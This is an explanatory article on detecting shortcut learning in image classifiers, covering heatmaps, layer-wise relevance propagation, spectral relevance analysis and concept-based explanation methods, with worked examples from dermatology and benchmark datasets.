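# Detecting Shortcut Learning by Splitting Explanations and Latent Representations into Concepts

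## What shortcuts are and why a heatmap may not reveal them

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches the right answers using a feature that has nothing to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a well-known case, a classifier that successfully detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

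An accuracy figure does not reveal this, so researchers have developed ways to inspect the model itself. Some methods break a model's explanations, or the internal representation of a model or dataset, into concepts, which are properties that a person can name, such as "metal token" or "fluid in the lung". An expert can then judge whether each concept should inform a diagnosis.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions, 200 of them malignant. Its dermatologists lay a ruler beside any lesion that worries them, so a ruler appears in 160 of the malignant images and 80 of the 800 benign ones. The hospital trains a neural network (layers of simple numerical units that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels) to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The rule "ruler means malignant" classifies 880 of the 1,000 images correctly without using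 any information about the skin. The network learns something close to that rule.

### Shortcut, spurious correlation, Clever Hans

The ruler is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the intended task and stops predicting the label when the data change. The statistical link between ruler and label is a spurious correlation, and it exists whether or not any model uses it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where the people who set the task consider only some of the features relevant. It defines any correlation between the target and any other feature as spurious, even if the correlation is perfect.

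Relevance therefore depends on the task. If the hospital wanted to predict which lesions its own doctors found suspicious, the ruler would be strong, legitimate evidence.

Papers use these terms slightly differently. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses "shortcut" only when a model relies on the spurious correlation, while Geirhos and colleagues use it for the decision rule and call the feature a "shortcut feature". Giving right answers by way of a shortcut has an older name, Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand questions and do arithmetic. Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. Many machine-learning papers also call the shortcut feature a "confounder". The survey advises against this because in causal analysis a confounder is a common cause of two things, and a ruler does not cause any property of the lesion.

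The survey distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so a bird classifier can rely on the background. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The ruler is an example of the second kind, because it got into the pictures through one clinic's habits.

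Ordinary training does not rule out such a feature. The network receives images and labels, with no statement of what makes a lesion malignant, so it can learn any rule that lowers the error. It may even learn to use the ruler more readily than the lesion, because training tends to favour features that are easy to fit and signals with little noise, and rulers vary less between photographs than melanomas do. Geirhos and colleagues point out that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, so collecting more images in the same way is unlikely to help.

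### Why a held-out test set does not help

The standard way to check a classifier is to test it on images set aside at random before training. In the invented hospital, these images contain rulers in about the same proportions as the rest, so the ruler rule scores about 88% on them as well. If the share of cancers stays the same, the model scores only 20% at a clinic that measures every lesion, because it calls them all malignant. At a clinic that owns no rulers, it calls every lesion benign, so it scores 80% but misses every melanoma.

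Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets by the data they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some rules that succeed there overfit, meaning they fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on new data from the same source but fail on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or mix. The intended solution works on all three kinds of data.

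In one toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position all predict the label equally well, so testing on similar images can't show which one a network uses. A plain three-layer network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label.

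Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation and test splits often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well during both model selection and evaluation.

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) arranged real skin images into "trap sets", in which artifacts such as rulers and ink marks correlate strongly with malignancy in the training images and in the opposite direction in the test images. Their networks did very well on the training and validation images, but on the test images one architecture reached an AUC of 52.6% and a smaller one 44.7%. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.)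 These results show how readily a network learns a strong shortcut, but they are weaker evidence about networks trained on ordinary skin data, because trap sets deliberately exaggerate the correlations.

Such tests are also limited as a way to find shortcuts, because somebody must already suspect the ruler to build a test set in which it appears with the opposite class.

### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

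An obvious way to start suspecting a shortcut is to check which parts of the image mattered. As an image passes through the network, every unit in every layer outputs a number, called its activation. The list of activations at one layer is the image's latent representation at that layer. Attribution methods work backwards from the network's score for "malignant" and assign each pixel a share of it, called relevance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, passes the score back through the layers while preserving its total. A heatmap shows each pixel's relevance over the photograph.

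Sometimes a heatmap is enough to reveal a shortcut. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. A heatmap that shows relevance in an otherwise empty corner needs little interpretation.

A heatmap that highlights the edge of a ruler is harder to interpret. The network may be responding to the regular spacing of the tick marks, or to any long straight line. It may also be using the ticks as a scale to estimate the lesion's diameter. Bissoto and colleagues note that dermatologists treat size as a valid characteristic, though no guidelines keep the sizes comparable between photographs. An expert would reject the first two strategies and might accept the third, but all three could produce the same heatmap.

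In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues examine a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts determined the prediction. Their heatmaps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird. *CRAFT* (2022), which presents a method for extracting concepts, is motivated by the same limitation, that heatmaps show "where" but not "what".

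A heatmap also merges several reasons into one picture. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, write the relevance of pixel *p* as a sum over concepts *k*:

R_p = Σ_k R_pk

Here R_pk is the joint contribution of that pixel and that concept. The equation holds under some assumptions about the model and the attribution method. The heatmap displays only the left-hand side. If a malignancy score of 10 consists of 5 from a ruler's tick marks, 3 from the lesion's colour and 2 from its ragged border, and the ruler lies against the lesion, the heatmap shows one warm patch. Contributions can also be negative, so a pixel that receives +0.4 through one concept and −0.4 through another looks irrelevant. In one of their examples, a heatmap for the class "basketball" separates into the court, the outfits, the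 faces and the ball.

The heatmap method itself can also mislead. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition diagnosis, applied the heatmap method GradCAM++ to a public collection of skin images and found that it consistently highlighted the ruler in the upper-right corner. The paper attributes this to GradCAM++'s strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. A highlighted ruler could therefore mean that the classifier depends on rulers or only that the method favours edges. Some shortcuts also have no location. If one clinic's camera gives every photograph a faint colour cast, a heatmap has no region to single out.

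### Concepts as units, directions and subspaces

To find out what a model responds to in an image, and not only where, researchers look for concepts in the latent representation. The activations at a layer form a vector **a** with D entries. In the simplest case, a concept corresponds to one unit, and its strength in an image is one entry of **a**. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter across the image, as a concept. In their bird classifier, they found a channel that they could label "red spot".

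Networks can spread a property over many units, so often no single unit matches anything a person would name. A concept can then be a direction, which is a vector **u** of D weights, and the weighted sum **u**ᵀ**a** gives the concept's strength. A single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. A concept that varies too much for one direction, such as rulers of several colours lying at all angles, can be a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few chosen directions. In the invented hospital, the network might have no "ruler unit" but still have a two- or three-dimensional subspace whose activations rise whenever a ruler is in the picture.

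Finding such a subspace would not convict the network, however.

### Correlated, encoded, used

An auditor who suspects the ruler can ask three things, and evidence on one of them is easy to mistake for evidence on another:

1. Does the ruler correlate with the label in the data?
2. Does the model encode the ruler, so that one could read its presence off the activations?
3. Does the model use the ruler for its prediction?

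If a feature has been labeled, we can check whether it is **correlated** with the class by counting, without a model. In the invented hospital, the correlation coefficient is 0.66. In real data, Bissoto and colleagues annotated rulers and six other artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from one skin-lesion dataset and 872 from another, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. The direction of the correlation can also differ. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports past findings that rulers are associated with the benign class in a large public collection, the reverse of the invented hospital.

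Yet the area outside the lesion also contains information about the label. In earlier work by members of the same group, networks trained on images with a black box over the lesion, hiding at least 70% of the picture, still reached an AUC of 71.1%, compared with 86.3% with intact images. When the team also replaced the background with an average image, the AUC dropped to 59.8%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the networks may combine many weak cues, but they think it more likely that the networks use subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. Because these networks were trained on covered images, the result shows that the data contain this information, but a network trained on intact images might not use it.

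The usual way to test whether a network encodes a concept is to train a linear probe, a small linear model that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. In the same study, separate networks trained to detect rulers reached an AUC of 98.2%. Rulers are therefore easy to learn, which is some reason to expect a diagnostic network to encode them, though nobody probed the diagnostic network itself. A network can also encode a concept without using it. Chormai and colleagues warn that some methods for extracting concepts may return directions that barely affect the model's output, and Achtibat and colleagues find that a strongly activated concept is not always useful for the prediction.

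The most direct evidence that a classifier uses a feature comes from changing that feature and leaving everything else alone. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a commercial, market-approved melanoma classifier this way. They took images of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers, one at a time. Without a bar, the classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst bar, the classifier called every mole a melanoma. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly.

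According to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), Winkler's group tested whether a pasted bar has a different effect from a real ruler and found no statistically significant difference. The experiment shows that the output depends on the bar, but not why. Bars may have accompanied melanomas in the training images, which would make the bar a shortcut, or they may have been unfamiliar and disrupted the network's predictions, which would not.

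### Overinterpretation

All of this assumes that a person can recognise the shortcut once it is found. That may not hold under overinterpretation, where a model classifies an input confidently from parts that mean nothing to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that image classifiers stayed confident with 95% of the pixels masked, when human observers could make out nothing in the rest.

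Overfitting lowers accuracy on test data from the same source, but the patterns behind overinterpretation are real regularities that recur in the test data, so accuracy stays high. Overinterpretation also differs from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead the model, because it occurs on unaltered pixels of ordinary images. Carter and colleagues mention dermatologists' rulers as a source of such patterns, which stretches the definition of overinterpretation a little, since anyone can recognise a ruler.

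### The steps of an audit

*Navigating Shortcuts* sorts detection methods into four families. The first monitors training, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. The second alters the inputs and measures the change in performance, which usually requires domain knowledge about what to alter. In the third, explanations are examined and an expert decides whether they reveal a shortcut. The fourth uses causal analysis.

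The survey groups several explanation-based methods that split things into separate parts under "disentanglement". Chormai and colleagues split the explanation. Carter and colleagues look for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the model confident. Another approach separates the features of a dataset by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few latent dimensions and reconstructs them from these. Sparse autoencoders similarly separate features inside large models by rewriting the models' activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

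No single method covers the whole audit. The methods that can find unexpected shortcuts are those that need no concept labels, but they also have limits. Delzer and Bender found that automated grouping of heatmaps works poorly for complex features and for shortcuts with very few counterexamples.

| Step | Model access | Concept labels | Retraining | Can it find a shortcut nobody suspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
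| Sort heatmaps into groups | Internals | No | No | Yes, if enough images share it |
| Split explanations into concept components | Internals | No | No | Yes |
| Inspect the latent dimensions of a dataset | None | No | Autoencoder only | Yes, but only as a correlation |
| Extract concepts with a sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | Autoencoder only | Yes |
| Measure reliance on listed concepts | Activations, often gradients | Yes | Small linear model only | No |
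| Find sufficient input subsets | Outputs; gradients for large images | No | Only to check that the patterns generalise | Yes, even one without a name |
| Test for signals experts cannot see | Depends on the test | No | For some tests | Yes, often without identifying it |
| Confirm the shortcut and correct the model | Outputs; internals for some corrections | Usually | For most corrections | No |

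## Sorting heatmaps into groups

A heatmap explains one prediction, and a dataset may contain thousands of images. Inspecting every heatmap by hand is slow, and people tend to look for what they already expect. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which automatically sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups, so that a person only has to inspect a few groups. SpRAy can work with various kinds of heatmap, but the paper used LRP.

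### How LRP assigns relevance

LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers, comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Suppose unit *k* has relevance R_k and receives input from several units in the layer below. Unit *i* in that layer has activation a_i and sends a_i·w_ik to unit *k*, where w_ik is the weight of the connection. The basic rule gives unit *i* the same proportion of the relevance as it supplied of the input:

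R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

The sum in the denominator runs over all units *h* that feed into *k*. The total relevance of unit *i* is the sum of what it receives from every unit above it.

For example, take a tiny network that reads two pixels, one on a ruler with value 1 and one on a lesion with value 2. It has two hidden units, A and B, and no constant terms:

- A = 2×1 + 1×2 = 4
- B = −1×1 + 2×2 = 3
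- malignancy score = 2×A + 1×B = 8 + 3 = 11

In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 8 and B receives 3, because those are their contributions to the score. Half of A's input came from the ruler pixel, so that pixel gets 4, half of A's relevance. B's input was −1 from the ruler pixel and 4 from the lesion pixel, so its relevance of 3 splits into −1 and 4.

| | Through A | Through B | Total |
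|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler pixel | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Lesion pixel | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The pixels' relevances add up to the output, 11. The −1 means the ruler pixel lowered the score through B. A heatmap shows only the last column.

Preserving the total does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that preserves the total but gives every input a relevance score with the same sign as the output, even inputs that count against the class. The basic rule also fails when the denominator is zero. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, so LRP heatmaps of the same prediction can differ between versions.

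### How SpRAy groups the heatmaps

SpRAy has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20×20 grid, which turns a heatmap into 400 numbers. Grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of images (about 7 for 1,000 images, with the natural logarithm).
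4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and assign each heatmap to a cluster.
5. Have a person inspect each cluster and decide what its heatmaps have in common.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry of W for two heatmaps is 1 if a link joins them and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the number of links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them.

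Suppose there are five heatmaps, three linked to one another and the other two linked as a pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If one extra link joins the groups, only one eigenvalue remains zero, but the second is still small. The smallest three are then 0, 0.52 and 2.31. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still suggests two clusters. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so SpRAy relies on such gaps. (Lapuschkin's team used a normalised Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.)

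An auditor can also compare eigenvalues across classes and start with the classes that have unusually clear clusters. A two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps can help with the inspection, but SpRAy does not need it.

### The horse and the source tag

The best-known SpRAy result, from 2019, comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local image patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. Both recognised horses about equally well; average precision was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

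In the network's heatmaps, the relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, while in the Fisher vector classifier's it was often on the source tag, the copyright notice at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had the tag, all of them from the same horse-themed website. The benchmark had been in use for years before anyone noticed this.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth values, and SpRAy separated four strategies. Heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two clusters highlighted the tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. When the team applied the same analysis to the network's heatmaps, or to the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates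 a single cluster. Grouping the photographs would therefore not have exposed the tag.

The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse that the Fisher vector classifier had classified correctly. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These are individual examples, but across the whole test set the classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones.

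The classifier's design probably contributed. It summarises the whole image and seven parts separately, including the four quarters, so a mark that always appears in the same corner has its own set of inputs. The linear model can give those inputs a large weight.

The aeroplane class is better evidence than the horse class that SpRAy can find an unknown shortcut, because members of the team had already found the horse tag by inspecting heatmaps manually. The deep network needed square inputs, so the team had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. In aeroplane photographs, this often produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom. Manual inspection of all 20 classes had missed the problem, but SpRAy found a small cluster of heatmaps that highlighted these bands.

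To check this, the researchers changed the padding. Random noise at the borders lowered the aeroplane score the most. Plain sky-blue padding lowered it much less, and raised it on pictures without aeroplanes. The network mainly used the aeroplane itself, with the bands as an additional cue.

Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute where several of SpRAy's inventors worked, reports similar findings in ImageNet and in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images. Anders and colleagues later developed ways to remove such behaviour from models.

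### What the groups can miss

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so two heatmaps are similar only if their relevance lies in the same places. The tag, for example, was one artefact but formed two clusters because its position on the grid differed between portrait and landscape images.

An artefact whose position varies more may not form a cluster at all. Suppose two heatmaps each have a total relevance of 1, concentrated in a single but different cell of the 20×20 grid. The Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences) is √2, or about 1.41, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. Each is only about 1.00 from a heatmap that spreads the same total evenly over all 400 cells. In the invented hospital, a ruler may lie on any side of a lesion, so many ruler heatmaps could end up closer to a diffuse heatmap than to each other.

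A coarser grid reduces the problem, because small shifts then stay within a cell, but it also blurs the heatmap. For future work, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using the heatmaps' Fourier transforms, which describe patterns by their spatial frequencies. This could help because shifting a pattern does not change the strength of each frequency, as long as the pattern is not cut off at the edge.

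SpRAy also assigns each heatmap to exactly one cluster. If a classifier recognises a horse partly from the tag and partly from a hurdle, the image's heatmap goes into whichever cluster it resembles more, and the clustering does not separate the two reasons. Separating them requires splitting each explanation, as Chormai and colleagues do.

A shortcut may also affect nearly every image in a class, in which case the largest cluster is the suspicious one. In almost all the boat pictures, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Parts of the boats that hid the water counted against the class. A person therefore has to inspect the main group as carefully as the small ones.

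### Models trained without labels

SpRAy groups explanations of a class score, but many models learn without class labels. Some learn a general representation of images, and other developers then train small classifiers on top of it. A shortcut in the representation could affect many later tasks.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as "Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models", but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The main analysis explains why a model represents two images as similar, and does not use SpRAy's clustering.

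The explanation method, BiLRP, takes the similarity of two images to be the dot product of their latent representations, which means multiplying the two activations of each unit and adding up the results. BiLRP applies LRP to each unit *k* in both images and multiplies the relevances:

R_ij = Σ_k R_i(k) · R′_j(k)

Here R_i(k) is the relevance of pixel *i* in one image for unit *k*, and R′_j(k) is the relevance of pixel *j* in the other image. The score R_ij is high if both pixels strongly activate the same units, for example when both images contain similar lettering.

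The medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with their captions. The team trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a large hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller online collection with both positive and negative cases.

The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases) was 88.6%. On the smaller collection alone, it fell to 75.2%, and the classifier mislabeled 40% of the negative X-rays as COVID-19. BiLRP showed that pairs of positive X-rays were similar largely because both contained text-like annotations. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the researchers' institute,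 PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP.

The 40% is a rough estimate because the test set contained only 25 negative images from the smaller collection, 10 of which were misclassified. The accuracy figures also don't separate the effect of text from other differences between the two collections.

Tests on ordinary photographs give clearer evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP and two models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, that learn by matching altered versions of the same image. They trained linear classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. In the fish pictures, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

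The team then put the logo on every truck image, so it no longer indicated a garbage truck. For fish, they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with an ordinary network trained on labels for comparison.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
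| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy when the logo appeared everywhere, so the logo did not simply make the pictures harder to classify. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. The fish results are harder to interpret because the test images changed, and even the network trained on labels lost 2 points. Barlow Twins' loss of 7.5 points is clearly larger than that, but CLIP's loss of 2.7 is not.

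The paper attributes these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Captions often mention names or words visible in an image, so reading text helps CLIP match images to captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare different crops of the same image, and detecting a person in the middle is often enough to match them.

The team also studied anomaly detection, where a model learns from normal examples and flags unusual ones. The paper claims to be the first to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detector it examined, at least in some cases.

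Kauffmann's team tested a simple detector, D2Neighbors, on photographs of industrial products. It flags a product if its image differs too much, pixel by pixel, from the nearest images of intact products. To explain its scores, the researchers converted each image into spatial frequencies and back, which leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. The relevance of frequencies can reveal a shortcut that isn't tied to one place in the image. Much of the relevance fell on the defects, but some fell on fine, high-frequency detail in the background.

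The researchers then shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such detail. D2Neighbors' F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred the inputs so that D2Neighbors could no longer use the fine detail, it scored 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one.

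## Splitting one explanation into concept components

Chormai and colleagues split the explanation of each image into parts, whereas SpRAy sorts whole heatmaps. If a network classifies a lesion as malignant partly because of its border and partly because of a ruler, they aim to produce one heatmap for the border and another for the ruler, which add up to the original.

### From output to concept to pixel

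Suppose the units at some layer fall into K groups, each of which responds to one concept. Attribution first divides the output score among the groups, so that concept *k* receives a relevance R_k. It then divides each R_k among the pixels, which gives the joint contributions R_pk.

With LRP, the second step is an ordinary backward pass, except that at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of every group other than group *k* to zero before continuing to the pixels. In the small network used above to explain LRP, if we treat the hidden units A and B as two concepts, the relevance that reaches the pixels through A is the heatmap for one concept, and the relevance that reaches them through B is the heatmap for the other.

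The same two steps also work with other attribution methods. With LRP or gradient × input (which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output), the concept heatmaps add up to the original at every pixel. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of other features, are too slow to compute for both steps, so Chormai's team approximates the second. The scores still add up to the correct total across all concepts and pixels, but the concept heatmaps may not add up to the original at a given pixel.

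### Single channels as concepts

The simplest groups are the network's own channels. Achtibat and colleagues use them in concept relevance propagation (CRP), which adds one factor to the LRP rule:

R_(i←j) = m_j · R_j · a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj

The factor m_j is 1 if unit *j* belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Selecting channels at two layers shows how a concept depends on simpler ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, for example, part of the evidence for an "animal on branch" channel came from lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

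A channel has no name, so a person has to name it by looking at example images. These are usually the images that activate the channel most. Since a strong activation may not affect the prediction, CRP instead selects the images in which the channel is most relevant to a chosen class, and shows only the relevant parts.

In an ImageNet photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a watermark. Judging by the images that activated them most, the channels responsible for this band detected white strokes, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the model mainly used these channels for written characters. Setting the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another, showed that the watermark helped the prediction, but that the model had enough other evidence to recognise the safe without it.

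The team found more shortcuts by searching for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see with the naked eye. But the model also used channel 361 to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting the channel would remove some legitimate evidence along with some of the shortcut.

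CRP requires no fitting, works on a single image and takes about as long as a backward pass. However, an auditor may have to look through hundreds of channels, and a concept can be spread over several of them. Merging channels that respond to the same things is risky because they can have opposite effects on a prediction. Achtibat et al. found four channels that responded to buttons or keys in pictures of both laptops and remote controls. Two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

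The researchers also tested whether CRP helps people recognise a shortcut. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and a second that did not rely on it. They recruited 25 participants online for each explanation method and asked them to decide whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
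|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

With integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the image, participants performed close to chance but reported the highest confidence. They rated CRP lowest for clarity. Even with CRP, they blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence. They also knew in advance which artefact to look for, so the study is better evidence that CRP helps check a suspicion than that it helps find an unknown shortcut.

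### Rotating the axes

If a concept is spread over several channels, the groups have to consist of directions that combine them. Chormai and colleagues get such groups by inserting a "virtual layer" into the trained network. It multiplies the activations **a** by an orthogonal matrix U, whose columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and then immediately undoes the multiplication. The columns of U form K blocks, U_1 to U_K, and each block spans the subspace of one concept:

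**h**_k = U_kᵀ**a**

**a**′ = Σ_k U_k **h**_k = U Uᵀ**a** = **a**

The first line gives the coordinates of the activations in subspace *k*. The second recombines the subspaces. Because U Uᵀ is the identity matrix, the later layers receive the original activations and the predictions don't change. But each concept has its own units between the two multiplications, so LRP can filter by concept.

The relevance of a subspace follows from the LRP rule. Suppose the backward pass has assigned relevance R_j to activation a_j. Subspace *k* supplies the part (U_k **h**_k)_j of that activation, so it receives the same proportion of R_j. Let c_j = R_j / a_j, or 0 if the unit is inactive. Adding up over all units gives

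R_k = Σ_j (U_k **h**_k)_j c_j = (U_kᵀ**a**)ᵀ(U_kᵀ**c**)

The vector **c** describes how the model responds to each activation. For gradient × input, **c** is the gradient. For a subspace with a single direction, R_k is the concept's strength in the image multiplied by the strength of the model's response to it. A concept that is clearly present but has no effect on the output therefore gets a relevance of zero.

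For example, a layer might have two units, with activations **a** = (3, 1) and response **c** = (1, 2). The second row of the table uses axes rotated by 45 degrees, which point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Axes | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 2.83 × 2.12 = 6 | −1.41 × 0.71 = −1 | 5 |

The total is **a**ᵀ**c** for any orthogonal axes, but the parts change with the axes. Both components support the prediction on the original axes, while one counts against it on the rotated axes. A statement such as "the ruler contributed 6" therefore depends on the whole set of axes, and the prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one set. Chormai and colleagues propose two criteria for choosing.

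### Finding the most relevant directions

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the directions with the most relevance on average, usually over images of one class. Take a single direction **u** of length 1. Its relevance in one image is (**u**ᵀ**a**)(**u**ᵀ**c**), which equals **u**ᵀ(**a** **c**ᵀ)**u**. Its average over the images is

**u**ᵀM **u**, with M = E[**a** **c**ᵀ]

where E stands for the average. This is a plain number, so transposing it changes nothing, and **u**ᵀM **u** equals **u**ᵀMᵀ**u**. The average relevance is therefore also ½ **u**ᵀΣ **u**, where Σ = M + Mᵀ is a symmetric matrix. To maximise it while keeping the length of **u** at 1, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative of

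½ **u**ᵀΣ **u** − ½ λ(**u**ᵀ**u** − 1)

to zero. The result is Σ **u** = λ **u**, so **u** must be an eigenvector of Σ, and its average relevance is λ/2. PRCA takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for a subspace of *d* dimensions. Any standard eigenvalue solver can do this.

Replacing **c** with **a** turns PRCA into principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean. PCA finds directions in which the activations are large, whether or not the model uses those directions. Suppose two photographs have activations (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and the response is (0, 1) for both. The first unit might track brightness, which varies a lot but has no effect on the diagnosis, and the second might track the ruler.

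| | Average squared activation | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 16 | 0 |
| Second axis | 1 | 1 |

In an audit, PCA picks the first axis, which represents a concept the model encodes, while PRCA picks the second, which represents a concept the model uses, to the extent that the attribution method measures use correctly.

A PRCA component can have more relevance than the entire output, because the remaining directions may count against the class. Its relevance therefore shouldn't be read as a percentage of the prediction. In the example with **a** = (3, 1), the most relevant direction has a relevance of 6.04 and the other −1.04. The same thing happened in VGG16, an older image classifier that Chormai's team tested. Over 50 ImageNet classes, the average relevance was 11.47 for the whole layer and 13.63 for the first PRCA direction.

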